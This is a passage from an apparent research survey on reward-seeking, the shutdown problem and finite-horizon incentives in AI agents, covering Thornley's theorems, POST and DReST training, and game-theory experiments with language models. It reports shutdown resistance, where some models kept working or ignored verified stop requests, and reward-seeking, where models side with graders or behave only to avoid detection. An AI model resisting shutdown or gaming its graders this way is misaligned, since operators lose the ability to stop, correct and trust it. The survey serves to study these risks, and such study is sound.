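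A second set of tests used harmless coding habits, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during the run. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the preference changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. The behaviour of these versions shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

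The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

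A model can also seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model would look safe in ordinary testing, but it behaves as its designers intended only because it expects the grader to reward that.

None of this measures how far ahead the model's goal extends. In the promise task, a model that wants a high score on this run breaks the promise, whether it wants the score for its own sake or to avoid changes to a goal it hopes to pursue next year. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't separate these two cases. They expect a model with the later goal to stop trying to please graders once graders can no longer affect anything it cares about, but their experiment didn't test this.

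Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting reward on the current episode, and argues that some closely related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model could want high scores in all its future runs. It would behave much the same in the promise task, but a guaranteed end to the current run wouldn't limit what it wanted.

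### Why traits spread during training

Reward-seeking can become more common even if no designer rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a small artificial example. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have a second trait. GRPO made this trait more common when it went together with high quality and rarer when it went together with low quality. If no available action had the trait, training couldn't change its frequency.

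The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each kind of behaviour spreads in proportion to its reward, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is 1 for behaviour with the trait and 0 for behaviour without it, $w$ is the reward, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of the behaviour has the trait and earns 0.6 on average, while the rest earns 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

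Applying this to the gold coins gives a rough idea of how strongly training acts on long-term goals. Suppose half of a model's behaviour comes from the goal of getting coins within ten minutes and half from the goal of getting coins over all time. If both earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and the shares don't change, however long training continues. If the longer-term goal reduces the reward by 1% in each round, the odds in its favour halve about every 69 rounds. If it slightly increases the reward, its share grows. A real network's goals are unlikely to be so separate, but the calculation shows why short episodes alone may not remove a long-term goal that doesn't reduce reward during training.

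In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups.

One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that aiming at whatever the grader rewards works in many different environments. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model in which more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking could become dominant by the end of training even when it was very rare at the start. Adding more kinds of short episodes could therefore strengthen a model's tendency to seek reward without making any episode longer.

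Van der Weij and colleagues measure how the frequency of a trait changes. Applying their framework to long-term goals would first require a way to recognise behaviour that comes from such a goal, and the o3 experiment doesn't provide one.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other dispositions, and developers could try to adapt it to this one. They might teach one copy of a model that its notes from this run will raise its score in a later run, and teach another copy that nobody will ever read its notes. If the first copy gave up more of its current score than the second to write good notes, its goal would evidently extend beyond the run. If neither copy gave up anything, the model might care only about the current run, or it might be protecting a longer-term goal by scoring well now, like the coin collector that takes 5 coins and leaves the 50.

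## Agents meant to stop whenever they are asked

An agent whose goals cover only its current run can still achieve less if that run is cut short. Dalrymple's laundry robot, for example, has good reason to stop after ten minutes, but it may resist an operator who tries to stop it after five. A scheduled end therefore doesn't help an operator who notices a mistake halfway through.

According to *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), an operator who wants to be able to stop an agent needs one that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the press, since an agent that wants to be switched off might misbehave until someone presses the button.

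### Three theorems about the button

Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to design agents that stop whenever they are asked. The theorems cover agents that don't maximise a sum of rewards, as long as the agents' choices follow certain rules.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause the press if it prefers to be shut down. The main assumptions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

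This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown. The second theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such preferences if its preferences are "complete". Completeness means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, they are exactly tied, so the slightest improvement to either one would make the agent prefer it.

Suppose an agent discovers facts, and always prefers more facts to fewer between runs of the same length. It can find zero to five facts in a short run or in a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If a short run with three facts ties with a long run with three, the agent must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

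The third theorem shows that the agent will also give up something it values to act on these preferences. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. If it values a shutdown at step 2 the same as finding nothing at step 2, it will give up the 50 facts to avoid the shutdown and find 101. More patient agents will give up more. Designers can make an agent less patient by choosing a lower discount factor, but Thornley points out that this also makes it less useful.

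A hard cap doesn't contradict any of the assumptions. In the example with 101 facts, the run ends at step 3 even if the agent avoids the earlier shutdown.

Designers could try to make the assumption about tampering false by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this is worth trying but that it can't provide real assurance. An agent can interfere with a shutdown button in many ways, including by misleading the person who would press it, and it might learn to avoid only the ones that training penalised. The dislike might also be too weak when the agent has more to gain from tampering than it ever did in training.

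Thorstad questions how much the first theorem shows, using the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. But such an agent might still try to avoid being asked, just as a dog might learn to eat such things out of sight.

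### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. Someone may have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still have none after the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. In a post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have such a gap between every two runs of different lengths. This is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in a run, and its length is the time until shutdown.

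"Preference" here means reliable choice. The fact-finding agent would always choose five facts over four when both runs are the same length. If it were offered a short run with no facts or a long run with five, it would sometimes choose the short run and sometimes the long one.

This gap is much wider than those people usually have. An extra billion dollars would settle nearly anyone's choice of career, but under POST no improvement, however large, can make the agent prefer one length to another. Thornley accepts that the comparison with people fails here, but sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size.

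### Comparing plans one length at a time

POST compares runs whose outcome is certain. In practice an agent chooses between plans that make some lengths more likely than others, so Thornley adds a second principle. Write $U$ for the agent's total points before shutdown and $L$ for the length of the run. Plan $X$ "timestep-dominates" plan $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid X, L=l] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid Y, L=l] \quad \text{for every possible length } l,$$

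and the inequality is strict for at least one length. The Timestep Dominance principle is that the agent always prefers the dominating plan.

In Thornley's example, an agent can either leave the shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking it takes effort and loses the agent one point at step 1. The run ends at step 2 or step 3.

| Plan | Total if the run ends at step 2 | Total if the run ends at step 3 | Expected total |
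|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button, even though this can gain it only one more step. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance compares the plans separately for each run length. Leaving the button alone is one point better in both columns, so this agent leaves it alone. Blocking has a higher expected total only because it makes the longer run more likely, and this agent ignores that effect.

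Thornley's central hypothesis is that all attempts to resist shutdown are like this one, because the agent could have spent the same time and computing power on its task. The hypothesis covers only deliberate resistance. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that sells lemonade puts its stand where it will attract the most customers, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance would even prefer that spot, since it earns more there however long it runs.

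The comparison also requires that both plans leave the same run lengths possible. If blocking made it certain that the run wouldn't end at step 2, the plans couldn't be compared in that column. Thornley answers that a careful agent never assigns zero probability to a real possibility, which is the same rule that kept the broomstick pouring water.

In many ordinary choices, no option dominates. Suppose the agent could also invest, for a total of 0 if the run ends at step 2 and 5 if it ends at step 3. Investing is then worse than leaving the button if the run ends at step 2 and better if it ends at step 3. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger principle, Neutrality+, which covers such cases. The agent adds up its expected points for each run length and ignores how likely its plan makes each length. With equal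 weights, investing scores 5, leaving the button 4 and blocking it 2, so the agent invests. It acts like a person who is sure they can't change when they will die, and so saves for old age but spends nothing on living longer.

### Training an agent to vary its length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test a way of training agents to satisfy POST. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in identical environments and can't remember the earlier ones. In run $i$ of the series, collecting a coin worth $c$ earns

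$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, $a$ is how many times it has already chosen its current length in this series, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by $m$ makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. Because the constant $\lambda$ is below one, the multiplier falls when the agent has chosen a length more often than its even share.

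With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, repeating the first run's length in the second run gives a multiplier of 0.95, and switching gives 1.05. An agent that chooses the same length 32 times in a row ends with a multiplier of about 0.2. It can't alternate because it doesn't know what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose at random. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that any policy that maximizes expected reward over such a series chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

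They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices. If it chooses length $l$ with probability $p_l$, its score in bits is

$$-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l .$$

An agent that always chooses the same length scores 0 bits. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability scores 1 bit, and one that chooses among four with equal probability scores 2 bits. If it chooses one of two lengths 90% of the time, it scores 0.47 bits. A separate usefulness score measures the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

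The first agents moved around grids of at most five by five squares, with coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained them on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms (PPO and A2C), and tested them on 200 grids with new designs.

| Training | Neutrality (at most 1 bit) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
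| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents were more useful on the new grids but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training grids. The agents are less neutral than their scores suggest, since an agent that scored 0.75 bits on every grid would choose one of the two lengths about 79% of the time.

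A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, came much closer to choosing long and short runs equally often. It read descriptions of similar grids and chose from five options. After training with the ordinary reward, it took the longer run and the bigger coin in all 1,000 test cases. After DReST training, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option.

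Cullen and colleagues then gave each model 100 situations in which it could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but doing so would lower its reward for each length. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. The DReST result is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would score about 50%.

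A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses a better test and two larger models. In one of the test's 500 situations, a model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, with a draft that scores 9. It can change the odds to 30% and 70%, but either draft will then score one point less. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would change the odds, while a neutral agent wouldn't.

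DReST training lowered the average probability of changing the odds from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both final figures are well below 50%, so random choice can't explain the result. Qwen tended to change the odds when doing so improved the score at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama tended not to even then, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against changing the odds at all. After training, changing the odds was almost never either model's most likely answer, but a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still give something up to delay shutdown about a quarter of the time.

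### If every run has the same length

DReST can't teach an agent anything about shutdown if all training runs have the same fixed length. With $k=1$, the agent has chosen the only available length in all $i-1$ earlier runs. The exponent is therefore $(i-1)-(i-1)=0$ and the multiplier is always 1, leaving an ordinary reward for collecting coins. The neutrality score is 0 for every policy, and the agent satisfies POST trivially because there are no two runs of different lengths to compare.

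An agent trained only on uninterrupted 500-step runs learns nothing about shorter ones. That would be harmless if the length couldn't change, but if an operator can stop the agent, a run can have up to 500 different lengths. Designers would have to let the length vary in training, for example by letting the agent ask for more time or stop early, as the later version of the paper recommends.

In deployment, the two methods complement each other. A cap limits how long the agent can run, and a neutral agent has no reason to use any resources to get around the cap or the button. A shutdown timer is less compatible with POST because it works by making the agent strongly prefer stopping at step 600 to stopping at step 610, and POST rules out preferences between runs of different lengths.

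POST also does little to settle what continues after the run. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on LessWrong, a defender of the proposal conceded that a neutral agent would start other agents if this improved its results at every length. The defender expected exact copies to be neutral too, and expected that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them, so people would probably notice. The point about copies doesn't cover helpers of a different kind, such as an ordinary program with no time limit. The point about hiding covers hiding to avoid shutdown, but an agent might also hide its helpers because people would otherwise interfere with its task.

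### Models that kept working

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports over 100,000 trials of the maths test described earlier, run on 13 models. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, usually kept working despite a warning of shutdown.

Instructions made a large difference, depending on their wording and position. When the request to allow shutdown also covered unfinished tasks, Grok 4's resistance rate fell only from 72% to 67%, but it fell to 2% when the request took priority over all other instructions. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case, a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning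 Models*, an earlier post by the same researchers, also found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's models but did not always end it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who ran the Google DeepMind follow-up, argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when the two researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. That would be strange if the models valued their own survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified test or over many more trials.

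Thornley's theorems don't require an agent to have survival as a goal. A model with the goal of finishing its maths problems already prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Explaining the behaviour by task completion makes it less sinister and easier to correct, but operators still need to know whether the model will stop when their instructions are incomplete.

Thorstad's main concern, however, is whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad considers the evidence for this weak. The maths problems couldn't hurt anyone, the study used a single task, and once the models had been asked to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. The low rates in most of the other models could equally be evidence that resistance is uncommon.

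### Requests that the agent can verify

The objection about a single task is now somewhat weaker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when a request to stop is inserted into a recording of an agent at work. It uses 50 tasks each from software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). With seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, this came to 63,000 tests.

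A model that ignores a request to stop may doubt that the request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check whether it carried the operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line work and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. In most of the failures on the first two, the model carried on with the task without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

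They also ran a smaller set of tests in which the agent could not verify the request, and another in which the request was a fake planted in a file or database that the agent read. The results for command-line work were as follows.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with verification | Ignored a genuine request, without verification | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
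| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify stop requests, those that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check signatures, it complied with every genuine request. Some apparent resistance to stopping is therefore caution, which designers can address by authenticating stop requests.

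Caution doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model explained that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was told in one order to stop and that its token budget was nearly used up, it replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

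Resistance also didn't fade steadily as the work went on. On software repairs, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and the models' explanations more often cited being nearly finished. This looks more like the behavior of an agent rewarded for finishing than of one rewarded for each step. On command-line work, the rate peaked near the middle and then fell, mainly because Qwen treated the requests as suspicious less often.

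These tests measured whether a model stopped when told to. In the two benchmarks, the software didn't carry out the models' commands, so a failure there means the model tried to continue its task, which is much milder than disabling a shutdown mechanism.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse. The DReST agents' usefulness scores match or exceed those of agents with ordinary training, which seems to answer this objection. But the scores measure how well an agent did only relative to what was available at the episode length it chose. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent, which chooses each length equally often, gets the highest possible usefulness score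 but collects 3 on average, compared with 4 for an agent that always delays shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and plan to measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, because they plan much as an ordinary agent would if it couldn't influence when it was shut down. In the speech-writing example, the neutral agent loses only the half point it could have gained by changing the odds, a gain its operators wanted it to give up.

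The drawback is greater when the agent decides when to finish. Suppose the coding agent can submit the same patch at step 5 or step 20, and that submitting ends the run. If that counts as choosing a length, a neutral agent has no preference for submitting promptly, and a reward for early completion would train the preference that POST is meant to exclude. Designers could avoid this by counting only shutdowns by the operator or the cap, and keeping the agent running but idle after it submits. The agent would then have a reason to submit early whenever an earlier patch was worth more in a run of the same length.

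## Agents that know which round is the last

An agent that knows when its episode will end can plan around it, and if it earns points steadily, it has less and less to gain from resisting shutdown as the end approaches. But a known end can also undo cooperation between agents, and it can make gambling worthwhile for an agent that won't bear the losses.

### Why cooperation unravels

The usual model of the first problem is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player tries to maximise its own total over all the rounds.

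Within a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a player who cooperates and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. The only reason to cooperate is that the other player may respond in later rounds.

Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can respond after round 10, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same argument, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to the first round. Each player ends with 10 points, although both would have had 30 if they had cooperated throughout.

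The first step of this argument needs much weaker assumptions than the rest. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its opponent. Whether to defect earlier depends on those beliefs. Against an opponent that cooperates until someone defects, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 32 points. A player has a reason to defect in round 9 only if it expects the opponent to defect in round 10 anyway. To defect from the start, it has to believe that the opponent will follow the whole chain of reasoning and expects it to do the same.

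### A random end and the one-half threshold

Now suppose that no round is certain to be the last, and that after each round the game continues with probability $g$. A point earned $t$ rounds ahead is then worth $g^t$ points, as with a discount factor. Suppose also that the opponent uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points per round. Defecting at once earns 5 points, followed by 1 point in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

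$$\frac{3}{1-g} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{g}{1-g}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad g \ge \frac12 .$$

Two players who both use grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, since two players who always defect also have no reason to change, whatever the value of $g$.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with stopping chances above and below this threshold. Models from Google and OpenAI played against each other and against ten fixed strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each prompt contained the payoffs, the stopping chance, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise total score. A tournament had five phases, and after each the more successful strategies could gain copies at the expense of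 the others. The results for the newer pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were as follows:

| Chance of stopping after each round | Cooperating against grim trigger | Defecting against grim trigger | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 points | 8 points | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points | 2% | 96% |

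Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from cooperating. In the 75% tournament, the number of Gemini players rose from 2 of 24 to 16, and no GPT-4o mini players were left by the third phase.

The models also explained each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of these explanations, and report that Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% of its sampled explanations and OpenAI's models in 76% of theirs. Their breakdown by type of tournament gives lower totals, about 70% and 58%, so the difference between the two companies' models is more reliable than the exact figures. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance of stopping but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game went on.

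Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the stopping chance, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) avoided the second problem by having people play robots that they knew used grim trigger. The same design would better isolate the effect of the horizon on language models.

Pal and colleagues instead asked five models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. As the chance of stopping rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as expected, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their strategies.

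### What models do in a stated last round

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play ten-round games against each other. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, while the other four still never defected. GPT-5 therefore earned 32 points against each of the others, which earned 27.

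GPT-5 took only the first step of the backward induction, which was the best response to opponents that would have cooperated to the end. The other models may not have noticed the opportunity, or may not have been trying to maximize their points. In a version of the game without a stated end, adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost all the time.

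Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses a public goods game to separate a model's response to the kind of horizon from its response to the last round. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who gives a token loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one player would do better still by giving nothing.

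The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known end. Smaller versions gave the same amount in both cases. But when told in the prompt that the current round was the last, the largest version still gave its usual amount in all but one setting, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Contributions from people in the same game fell by about 0.9 tokens per round.

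Teo concludes that the large model associates endless games with cooperation and doesn't work out what the current round implies. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the model reasons about the last round and prefers to keep giving. The experiment measured contributions, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Teo contrasts this with an earlier paper, describing frontier models as collapsing to defection in the last round. That paper, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), reports more mixed results. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and told them how many rounds each game had. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, more than half the time in each of rounds two through nine, and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated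 in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost all first rounds and 57% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% of last rounds for people in similar games.

Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to these games. The last round may also have changed Claude's behaviour even less often than the 57% suggests. The frontier models played against fixed strategies, including some that always defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. Much of its decline in cooperation could therefore be retaliation, but retaliation can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop to zero between rounds nine and ten.

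Teo suggests that larger models can do the backward induction that Qwen can't. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B is more than twice as large as the largest Qwen model in the study and never defected in Pal and colleagues' games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length came closer to the theoretical prediction of defection in finite-horizon games, while some chat models kept cooperating. Training probably matters too, so designers can't assume that different models will treat a known last round the same way.

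### Gambling with a limited budget

A known end can also change how an agent acts when it has no other agents to deal with. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose rewards and losses go into a budget. The run ends after $T$ steps, or earlier if the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of $b$, an outcome worth $R$ changes its score by

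$$\max(-b,\ R).$$

In one example, an AI assistant has to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves when the assistant has used up their patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme one. Suppose the budget is 10 and one step remains.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Average outcome | Average change in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
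| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but the agent gives the extreme one because it has only 10 points left to lose. A loss of 100 would take no more from it than a loss of 20, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often. The agent makes this choice by maximising its expected score, without any built-in preference for risk.

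The agent is more cautious when it has more time left, because running out of budget loses all the points it could have earned later. Suppose it starts with a budget of 1. By asking for more detail 20 times, it can safely raise the budget to 21, enough to survive one bad moderate answer. Two successful extreme answers would get it there in 2 steps, with about a 10% chance of ending the run on the way. If later steps are worth about 7 points each, the safe route loses 126 points by taking 18 more steps. The risky route loses, on average, about a tenth of the agent's later points, or about 70 points with 100 steps to go and 140 with 200. Ignoring any later failures, the two routes break even at about 180 steps. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the exact best policies and found that the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

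The paper also proves, more generally, that an agent with a large enough budget always chooses the action with the best average outcome, and that the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. With a small budget, the agent favours the action most likely to keep the run going when many rounds are left, and the action with the best upside when few are left.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way by offering them a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays \$1. The gold coin wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. The player starts with \$1 and stops playing if the money runs out. With three rounds, starting with the gold coin leaves the player with \$6.88 on average, and starting with the silver coin leaves \$6.50. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time leaves \$11, while starting with gold leaves \$10 on average.

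Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for the three-round game and silver for the ten-round game. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver both times. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the models' written reasoning wasn't always sound. For the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a full \$10 loss in the last round, although a player with \$1 can't lose that much. Its choice was still correct. Still, the pattern suggests that models better at planning could be more likely to gamble as a run ends.

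### When the human looks further ahead

The limit on the agent's losses is a problem because someone else may have to bear the rest. If the extreme answer goes badly, the assistant loses 10 points and the user suffers the other 90. A larger penalty for this outcome wouldn't help, since the agent can't lose more than its budget whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that designers can instead raise the reward for an action that never leads to the bad outcome, if such an action exists. In the last step of the example, the designers would have to add more than 8 points to the reward for asking for more detail.

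This limit on penalties comes from how the model scores outcomes. If designers can record the whole loss when a run ends, as with the penalty for a forced end in shortest-path problems, the distortion would disappear. The assistant would then compare average outcomes of 1, 7 and 4.5 in the last step and give the moderate answer.

Even if the agent bears every loss in full, it may plan for a shorter period than the human cares about, perhaps because its designers set a short horizon or because planning further ahead takes too much computing. An assistant that plans 100 steps ahead can choose a tempting but risky action even though its user would benefit from 200 steps of help. How much further it must plan before it becomes cautious depends on how much more likely that action is to end the run than the safer alternative. If the difference is small, the horizon may have to be much longer.

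Chained runs can create this mismatch even when each run is a sensible length. Suppose the user's patience carries over from one run to the next, but the assistant counts only the points from its current run. It then has a reason to use up the remaining patience in its last few steps. Designers could add a bonus for ending the run with some patience left. In the last step of the example, a bonus of more than 160 points would make asking for more detail the best choice, because the extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing the bonus. The agent would have to get the same bonus if an operator stopped it early, or it would have a new reason to resist being stopped.

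### Hiding the end while keeping the cap

A hard cap ends a run whether or not the agent knows about it. To avoid the problems of a known end, designers can therefore hide the last step or make it random and still guarantee that the run will end.

Randomising when a match ends isn't enough in theory if everyone knows the maximum number of rounds. The tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros had a random end and a cap of 30 rounds. Players who knew about the cap would have no reason to cooperate in round 30, and backward induction would start from there. In practice the damage might be small. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, only about 4.7% of matches would reach round 30, and a player that defected only in that round would gain 2 points in each of them. As Payne and Alloui-Cros describe them, the prompts included the stopping chance but not the cap.

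If the cap is hidden, cooperation can survive in theory even when the players know almost exactly when the game will end. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, shows that cooperation is possible when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, even if the players' deadlines are strongly correlated. *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment with people in which each player was told a number that was either the true number of rounds or five fewer. Both players knew that the game would end, and each knew that the other knew, but the exact end wasn't common knowledge.

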